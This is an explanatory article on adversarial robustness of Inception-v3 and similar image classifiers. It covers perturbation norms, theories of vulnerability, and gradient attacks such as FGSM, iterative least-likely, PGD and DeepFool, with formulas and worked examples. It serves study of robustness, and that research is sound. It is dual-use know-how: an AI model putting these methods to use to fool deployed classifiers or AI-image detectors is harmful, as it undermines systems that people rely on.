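# Adversarial robustness of Inception-v3 and similar image classifiers

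## Inception-v3, its task, and how a small change to an image is measured

Inception-v3 is a neural network, published by Google researchers in 2015, that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It labels about 78% of test photographs correctly, but someone with a copy of the network can make it mislabel almost all of them with changes too small to see. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person would still label it correctly. Researchers first described adversarial examples in 2013, and Inception-v3 later became one of the standard networks for studying them.

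In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye starts with a photograph of a cat that Inception-v3 labels correctly. A short program then changes the colour values to raise the probability of an arbitrarily chosen label, "guacamole". No value changes by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. After 100 rounds, the network gives "guacamole" a probability of about 99%. Athalye could see no difference between the two pictures. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* has a similar case, a tabby cat that the same network labels "desktop computer".

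### The network and its test

The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition based on it, which began in 2010 and drew teams from more than fifty institutions. Inception-v3 learned to sort images into the competition's 1,000 classes. The test uses the 50,000 validation images, which are not used in training.

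Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly with its first choice. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 21.2% for Inception-v3, or 78.8% accuracy, after excluding about 1,800 blacklisted images. On all 50,000 images, the error was about 0.2 points higher. Other copies of the network are slightly less accurate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured 78.4% on a copy they trained, and the copy included in the Keras software library reaches 77.9%.

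The input is a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels with red, green and blue values at each pixel, or 268,203 numbers in total. It first passes through a few ordinary convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Ten Inception blocks follow, each of which applies several convolutions of different sizes to the same input and stacks the results. Along the way, the image shrinks to a grid of 35 by 35 positions, then 17 by 17, then 8 by 8, while the number of values at each position grows. Pooling over the last grid leaves 2,048 numbers, the network's features, and a final layer turns these into one score per class. The network has about 24 million adjustable weights.

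### Logits, loss and gradient

The 1,000 raw scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. The model picks the class with the largest logit as the label, so a correct label becomes wrong once a wrong class's logit exceeds the right class's. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all 1,000 logits doesn't change them. A difference of 5 always makes one class about 148 times as probable as another.

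The loss measures how badly the network does on one image. For a label y, it is −log p(y), which is zero when the network assigns y a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. As Athalye's program ran, it printed a loss for "guacamole" of 4.19 at step 10 (a probability of 1.5%), 0.58 at step 20 (56%) and 0.0089 at step 100 (99.1%).

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using the gradient, a list of slopes that give the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, which gives one slope for each of the 268,203 colour values. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and indicates which values to raise and which to lower.

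Szegedy and colleagues point out that the slope of the loss with respect to logit k is p(k) − q(k), where q(k) is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. When the network is almost certain of the right class, all these differences are close to zero, and the slopes at the pixels shrink with them. An attack that follows the gradient can then fail even where a harmful change exists, which can make a defence appear to work. Inception-v3's training discourages such extreme certainty through label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class slightly above 0.9 and spreads the remainder over all the others.

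### Where the network is still in use

Inception-v3 is out of date as a classifier, since the best network in the Keras list has a clean accuracy of 86.7%, but it is still used to score the output of image generators. The usual score, the Fréchet Inception distance, is computed by taking the network's 2,048 features for many generated and many real pictures, fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each set, and measuring the distance between the two distributions. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) still describes this family of measures as widely used. *APEX* (2026) lists two more scores that depend on the same network, the Inception Score, which uses its class predictions, and the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the features without assuming a Gaussian shape.

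Dissatisfaction with this practice is growing. The best generators now score better than real validation photographs on the Fréchet Inception distance, although people can still tell the two apart. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) takes this as a sign that a score based on one dated set of features is no longer informative. It proposes a replacement that averages over six networks, including Inception-v3.

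Researchers also still use Inception-v3 to test attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than one hundred attacks and chose Inception-v3 as one of their four convolutional test networks. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) includes it among five. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compared networks on medical images and found Inception-v3 the easiest convolutional network to fool. Attacks made on other networks succeeded against it 81.2% to 82.4% of the time, compared with 72.0% to 73.5% for ResNet50, a network of similar size.

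### Measuring the change

Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and δ = x′ − x the change, a list of 268,203 differences. The perturbation class is the set of changes an attacker may make, for example all changes of at most 4 grey levels per colour value, or all rotations up to 30 degrees. The budget, ε, is the largest size of change allowed within that class. A claim that a network is robust is meaningful only if it specifies both the class and the budget.

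For changes to colour values, size usually means one of three norms:

- ℓ∞, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value.
- ℓ2, written ‖δ‖2, is the Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up, take the root.
- ℓ1, written ‖δ‖1, is the sum of the absolute changes.

Kurakin and colleagues give ε in grey levels from 0 to 255, while much other work rescales the values from 0 to 1, so four grey levels become 4/255. ℓ2 and ℓ1 lengths normally use the 0 to 1 scale. Whatever the norm, the altered values must also stay within the range of a valid image.

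The norms constrain one another. For an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The ℓ2 length of a change to an image is at least the largest change to any single value and at most √d times that, where d is the number of values in the image. The lower bound holds because the square of the largest change is one term of the sum under the root. The upper bound holds because that sum has d terms and none exceeds the square of the largest change. For Inception-v3, d = 268,203 and √d ≈ 518, so changing every value by one grey level, 1/255, gives an ℓ2 length of 518/255, or about 2.03.

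| Change to a 299×299 colour image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1 grey level | 0.004 | 2.03 | 1,052 |
| Every value by 4 grey levels | 0.016 | 8.12 | 4,207 |
| Every value by 8 grey levels | 0.031 | 16.2 | 8,414 |
| Every value by 16 grey levels | 0.063 | 32.5 | 16,828 |
| Four values from 0 to 255, the rest untouched | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The first and last rows show very different changes with nearly the same ℓ2 length. An ℓ2 limit of about 2 lets an attacker either change every colour value in the image by one grey level or change just four colour values by their full range. An ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 allows only the first of these.

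The factor of 518 also matters when converting a guarantee from one measure to the other. A network that withstands every change of ℓ2 length 2.03 also withstands every change of one grey level, but withstanding every change of one grey level guarantees only an ℓ2 distance of 1/255, about 0.004. The factor depends on image size, so ℓ2 figures for networks with different input sizes are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues, for example, shrink their images to 224 by 224 pixels, where one grey level everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 1.52.

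### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs one chosen wrong label, as with the guacamole, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The difference is large with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Tabby, tiger cat and Egyptian cat are separate labels, so an untargeted attack on an image of a tabby succeeds if the network outputs either of the other two.

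In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who can query the network and read its scores, those who see only the final label, and those who have no access to the target. The last group make their adversarial examples on a surrogate, a network they do have, and rely on the same images fooling the target. In *RAID*, a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note that full access is rare because most deployed detectors are proprietary. Researchers still study white-box attacks closely, because a defence that fails only when the attacker knows its weights depends on keeping them secret.

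Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack, perturbation class and budget. Images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack count as wrong. If a network has 78% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on half of the images the network had labelled correctly, robust accuracy is 39%. This figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might find harmful changes that the first one missed. Eddoubi and colleagues give the same warning about their own test, which can show that a detector is not robust but cannot show that it would withstand an attack designed for it.

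### How visible the usual budgets are

Papers on adversarial examples routinely call their changes imperceptible, often meaning only that the budget is small in some norm. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the norm as a proxy for human perception, and most work takes the proxy for granted. Three ℓ∞ budgets are common on ImageNet. Tests of defended networks mostly use 4/255 and work on training defences typically uses 8/255, while *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) calls 16/255 a standard choice for attacks. At 16/255, two equal neighbouring pixel values can end up 32 grey levels apart.

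People notice larger changes. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each photograph had been altered. Participants did poorly on the smallest changes, but they usually spotted changes of 4/255 or more, and at 8/255 they were right over 80% of the time. They had seen examples beforehand, so a casual viewer would presumably catch fewer. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side and rated the difference from 1 (not visible) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8 grey levels and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32.

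An attack at 16/255 can change visible details in an image as well as add noise. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows an attack on a defended network at this budget that removed the curb beside the track from a photograph of a bobsled and added faint shapes to the white background. The paper suggests that 16/255 may be too large for a fair test of robustness, which looks right given this example. An attack that needs 16/255 may well be useful to an attacker, but it should not be called "imperceptible" without testing whether people notice the change.

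The budget limits only the largest change to any value, so it does not determine how visible the overall change is. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared five attacks on systems that describe images in words. Under the same cap of 16/255, or 0.063, their average change per value ranged from 0.031 to 0.060. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible to people, yet it changes nearly every colour value and is very large in any ℓp norm. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial examples because, in their view, the norms do not match human judgement. Norms are still used largely because they are easy to compute and to prove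 things about.

A visibly altered image can still be an adversarial example if people still label it correctly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made few errors in naming images altered by 16 grey levels. They also found a faint effect on people when the changes were limited to 2 grey levels. Shown two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, people chose the version altered towards "cat" 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A neural network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

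## Why a change too small to see can flip the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. (Szegedy also led the Inception-v3 paper two years later.) Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 length that makes the network output l. An exact answer is out of reach for a deep network, so they used a gradient-based method to minimise

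c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping all pixel values valid. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts, and they searched for a value at which the label flipped. The method worked on every image they tried, in networks ranging from small digit classifiers to AlexNet, the best-known ImageNet network of the time. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per value on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels.

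Random changes reduced accuracy far less than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits barely readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%.

The changes sometimes fooled other networks trained on different images, so adversarial examples are not just an accident of one network's training. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Test digits altered to fool a network from one half fooled networks from the other half 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. When the team enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while the rate for random noise stayed below 3%.

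### A limit from the layers

The same paper gives a limit on how much a small change can grow inside a network. If layer k stretches any difference between two inputs by at most a factor Lₖ, then K layers in a row stretch it by at most

L = L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

For a convolutional or fully connected layer, Lₖ is at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The usual nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, never increases the distance between two inputs, and neither does max-pooling. For AlexNet's eight layers, the bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers.

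A small product of the layers' maximum stretch factors would prove that no small change can flip the label. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large product doesn't prove that one can, because there may be no input that every layer stretches to its limit. The product of 790,000 is therefore compatible with adversarial examples but doesn't explain them. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Random sampling would almost never hit a pocket, although there would be one near every image.

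### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that no pockets are needed. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score w·x. Adding a change η gives

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score the most, the attacker adds ε to each value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from those with a negative weight, so the perturbation is η = ε·sign(w). Each change then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, for a total of ε‖w‖₁.

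If random noise adds or subtracts ε at each value with equal probability, the contributions are the same size as in an adversarial change, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the variance is the sum of the terms ε²wᵢ², so the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂.

Suppose all weights have the same size m. The aligned change moves the score by εmd and the random one by about εm√d, so the aligned change is √d times stronger. For an input the size of Inception-v3's, d = 268,203 and √d is about 518. With m = 0.005 and a change of one grey level, the aligned change moves the score by 5.3 and random noise moves it by about 0.01. A shift of 5.3 in the difference between two logits is large and could easily flip a label.

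The attacker gains the most when the weights are equal. The factor drops to about 413 if the weights follow a bell curve around zero, and the attacker has no advantage if only one weight is non-zero.

Although a deep network isn't linear as a whole, designers build it from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced w with the gradient of the loss and changed each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On MNIST, changing each pixel by a quarter of its full range caused a 99.9% error rate in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. Training the deeper network on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When they moved one digit steadily along the attack direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines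 and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples lay only in tiny pockets.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to the similar weights that networks learn when trained on the same task. In one test, when a linear classifier and a deep network both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a classifier that responds only to inputs close to stored examples.

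### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the original score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so a larger image isn't necessarily easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Flipping 99% of the labels took a change with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, which is almost the same change per pixel. They also built a task that has no adversarial examples even for a linear classifier. One half of each image is noise and the other half is black in one class and white in the other, so the classifier learns to use only the informative half. Flipping its label requires a visible change, from black to grey or white.

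The objection holds for dimension alone, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with random noise. The linear account explains why an aligned change affects the output so much more than a random one, but not why the correct class leads by so little that an invisible aligned change is enough to flip the label.

Tanay and Griffin propose that small changes can flip the label because the boundary between two classes is tilted towards the training images. These images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and training constrains the boundary only where it crosses the sheet. The boundary can tilt until it runs close alongside the sheet without mislabelling any training images. A small change that moves an image off the sheet can then push it across the boundary. In their linear experiments, penalising large weights reduced the tilt and removed the strongest adversarial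 examples. Overfitting therefore contributes to the problem in linear classifiers, but it is less clear how much of this applies to deep networks.

Another test checked whether networks are linear between an image and its FGSM version. A network built from piecewise linear parts divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two images lie in different regions, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more region borders than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear account's basic assumption. The result does rule out the strict version of that account, but an attack only needs the slopes to keep pointing roughly the same way from one region to the next.

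### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the attacked weights respond to real patterns in the data that predict the label but that people don't notice. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, meaning that the feature agrees with the label on average. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

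Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class, say "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network outputs "cat". It still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should learn nothing useful from these images. Ilyas and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

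| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking because the visible content there is consistently paired with a wrong label. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats.

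In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on attacked images. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had good robust accuracy. When the researchers used an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had almost no robust accuracy.

The account explains well why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the altered images.

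Critics found gaps, and Ilyas and colleagues answered several of them. Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled set and accounts for a small part of its accuracy. The leak can't explain the last row of the table, where visible features lower accuracy. Goh also noted that the formal definition would count a robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one as "useful and non-robust". Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that a network trained on such mixtures would have failed their test.

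Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and that a new network learns nothing from. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't rely on these features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. The title of the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore overstates the case.

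It is also unclear how well people can see these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people agreed with the machine's label for adversarial images more often than chance. The essay also discusses whether the patterns are features of the objects themselves or artifacts.

More recent work supports the view that non-robust features help cause adversarial vulnerability. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tried to stop attackers from reconstructing the photographs used to train face classifiers. They trained the classifiers with steps that reverse adversarial training and so reward non-robust features. The classifiers stayed accurate but became easier to fool with adversarial examples.

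### What geometry makes unavoidable

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit on how robust any image classifier can be. The limit applies to every class that contains at most half of all possible images, which means all classes except possibly one. For images of n by n pixels with h colour channels, and any c > 0, less than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images in such a class keep their label under every change to 2 + c√h·n colour values.

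For Inception-v3's input, √h·n is again 518. Setting the share to 1% gives c ≈ 1.63, so an attacker can flip more than 99% of the images in the class by changing about 845 of the 268,203 values. A second theorem gives a better limit for ℓ2 length when each colour value has 256 levels. This limit is about 7.3, which is the ℓ2 length of changing every value by 3.6 grey levels.

The proof treats each possible image as a point and links two points if they differ in one colour value. In such a network, any set that contains at most half the points has most of its members near its edge. If many images in a class were far from the edge, adding all their neighbours within that distance would produce a set larger than the class, which is impossible because those neighbours all belong to the class.

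The theorem is correct, but it implies little about photographs. It counts all possible images equally, and nearly all of them look like static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction that a classifier could be robust on every one of them without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also gives no useful limit for ℓ∞, the measure of change used in most ImageNet tests, and it doesn't require the altered image to look the same to people. Dai and Gifford apply their result to human vision too, using the example of a line drawing of a parachute, which changes few pixels but adds an obvious meaning.

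*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews several other theorems based on different assumptions about where the images lie. Adversarial examples are inevitable if each class spreads out enough over the space of images, but not if the classes are concentrated enough. Photographs are highly concentrated, so geometry alone probably doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable.

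*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured the range of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. The researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. They repeated this many times, then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For ResNet-50, they varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. A class that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, including photographs of other things. Across 18 networks, those whose classes extended in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy.

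This vivid description of the problem may not explain much. Each sample starts as fresh noise and stops changing as soon as the network is confident, so if a short move is enough, the samples will vary in almost as many directions as the noise did. The high dimension may therefore partly restate the fact that almost any starting point is close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat".

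### Features that share directions

Another explanation looks inside the network. A layer with m values per input can represent more than m features if it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from other features, and it stays small on ordinary images because few features are active. An attacker can slightly activate many features at once, each with the sign that pushes feature j in the same direction. This is the linear argument applied to features instead of pixels. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and demonstrated such attacks in small artificial networks. Two papers from 2025 extend their work.

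Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task whose correct answer they could compute after any change to the input. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and networks with more overlap were easier to attack. Attacks transferred more often between networks that arranged their features alike. The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs were unrelated and each network found its own arrangement, and 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

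The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and reduced the last layer to two dimensions. The overlap between class directions then had a correlation of 0.89 with how an attack affected the other classes. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but haven't shown that it is necessary.

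Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. In small artificial networks, they confirmed that more superposition meant more vulnerability and found that adversarial training reduced both. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, proposing that an adversarial change activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, so a new network can learn those features from it. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. Adversarially trained copies had features that were easier to separate, which suggests less superposition, but nobody had a way to change the superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that the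 formula for the attack doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

Inception-v3's final layer computes scores for 1,000 classes from 2,048 features, so each class could have its own direction without overlap. Overlap could still arise there because training often leaves a layer using far fewer dimensions than it has. It could also arise in earlier layers, where the number of features is unknown.

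## Attacks that use the network's gradients, and what they do to Inception-v3

Gradient attacks differ in how they use the gradient of the loss to change the image. Some limit the size of the change and search for the most harmful one within that limit, and others search for the smallest change that makes the classifier predict a different label.

### One step

For an image x with correct label y, a loss J and a budget ε, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) described earlier returns

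x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y))

Kurakin and colleagues measured an error rate of 63% to 69% for Inception-v3 under FGSM, for budgets between 2 and 32 grey levels.

As an untargeted attack, FGSM may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. To get more serious mistakes, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, aimed at the class that the network considers least likely for the original image, written y_LL. The one-step version is

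x′ = x − ε·sign(∇J(x, y_LL))

The sign in front of ε is now negative because the attacker wants the loss for the target class to fall. This attack cut the accuracy of an undefended Inception-v3 from 78.4% to 30.8% at ε = 2 grey levels. Larger values of ε lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 27.2% at both 4 and 8 grey levels and 29.5% at 16.

A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget, since every change allowed at 8 grey levels is also allowed at 16, so the slight rise comes from the attack itself. FGSM and its least-likely variant compute the slopes only at the original image, so they move along the same straight line whatever the value of ε. The slopes are accurate close to the image but have changed 16 grey levels away, and the step can overshoot the part of the line where the network mislabels the image. In the physical-world paper, accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly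 level up to ε = 32 and approached zero only near 128, where the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the best step length for each image. One step then fooled Inception-v3 on all 1,000 test images, with an average length of about one grey level. This fits the idea that a fixed, longer step overshoots, although trying up to 100 target classes per image may also have helped. However, a single step rarely produces a chosen label. It reached a random target class for 2% of the images and the least likely class for none. The one-step least-likely attack must therefore work mainly by pushing images into a class that is neither the correct one nor the target.

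### Many small steps

The basic iterative method recomputes the gradient after each small step:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α·sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid range from 0 to 255. The iterated least-likely method subtracts the step instead of adding it and uses y_LL in place of y. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one grey level and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives two or three steps at ε = 2 and twenty at ε = 16. They chose these numbers so that the attack could reach the edge of the allowed set with a manageable amount of computation.

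| Attack on undefended Inception-v3 | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterated, away from the right class | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At ε = 16, the iterated least-likely method leaves about 350 of the 50,000 validation images correctly labelled. The right class is among the network's five most likely for only 4.4% of the images.

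The method that moves away from the right class levels off at about 26%, possibly because the gradients vanish when the network is nearly certain of that class. If the computer rounds them to zero, their sign is also zero and the image does not change. A loss for the least likely class avoids this problem at the start, when its gradients are close to full strength. But Inception-v3 was trained with label smoothing, so this may not be the whole explanation. When Carlini and Wagner ran an iterated gradient-sign attack and searched for the best budget for each image, it succeeded on every one, so the network itself does not protect these images.

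### An iterated attack by hand

Take an "image" with only two grey values, x₁ and x₂, and a linear classifier with the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 155

The label is A if s is positive and B if it is negative. The original image is (120, 80), so s = 240 − 80 − 155 = 5 and the label is A. The probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the loss is minus its logarithm. The slope of the loss is −2/(1 + eˢ) for x₁ and 1/(1 + eˢ) for x₂, which is about −0.013 and 0.007 at the original image. The attack uses only the signs of these slopes, so it lowers x₁ and raises x₂.

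With ε = 2 and steps of one grey level, the iterated attack goes as follows:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 | 5 | A |
| 1 | 119 | 81 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 118 | 82 | −1 | B |

Each step lowers the score by 2 + 1 = 3, the sum of the absolute weights, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is 5/3, or about 1.67 grey levels. With ε = 1 the attack would stay at (119, 81), because clipping would undo every further step.

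FGSM with ε = 2 reaches (118, 82) in one step. On a linear classifier, the slopes have the same signs everywhere, so repeating the step doesn't improve the attack. The large gap between one-step and iterated least-likely attacks on Inception-v3 shows that its slopes change a lot within 16 grey levels.

### Starting from a random point

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, is the basic iterative method with a random start. It picks a uniformly random point in the allowed set and then repeats

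xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α·sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

The projection Π moves a point to the nearest allowed one, which for an ℓ∞ budget means clipping. A random start helps if the gradient at the original image is close to zero or misleading. The attacker can also run PGD from several starting points and keep the best result.

In the two-value example with ε = 2, suppose the random start is (122, 79), where s = 10. The first three steps lead to (121, 80), (120, 81) and (119, 82), with scores of 7, 4 and 1. The fourth would lead to (118, 83), but 83 is three levels from the original, so the projection returns it to 82, giving a score of −1 and the label B. Kurakin and colleagues allowed two or three steps at this budget, which would not have been enough from this starting point.

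Mądry and colleagues tested whether the starting point affects PGD's results by running it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at points far apart, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. Their evidence comes from small images and a single loss function, and better gradient attacks have since appeared. PGD with random restarts is still the usual reference attack for ℓ∞ budgets, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

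Current tests also let the attack take more and larger steps. *CARD* (2026), a paper on training small robust networks, uses 20 steps of two grey levels at ε = 8, whereas Kurakin and colleagues used 10 steps of one grey level from a single starting point. Their 2016 figures are therefore loose upper limits on the network's robust accuracy.

### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), has no budget. It looks for the smallest change, normally in ℓ2 length, that produces any wrong label. For a linear classifier with two classes and score s = w·x + b, the exact answer is the straight line from the image to the boundary:

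r = −(s/‖w‖₂²)·w

In the example, w = (2, −1) and ‖w‖₂² = 5, so r = −(5/5)·(2, −1) = (−2, 1). The new point (118, 81) lies exactly on the boundary. DeepFool multiplies the change by 1.02 to cross the boundary, which gives a score of −0.1. The final change is 2.28 grey levels long, compared with 2.83 for the sign attack's change of (−2, 2).

A deep network has curved boundaries and many classes, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

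1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point.
2. For each wrong class k, divide the gap between its logit and the original class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. This estimates the distance to the boundary with class k.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to step 1.

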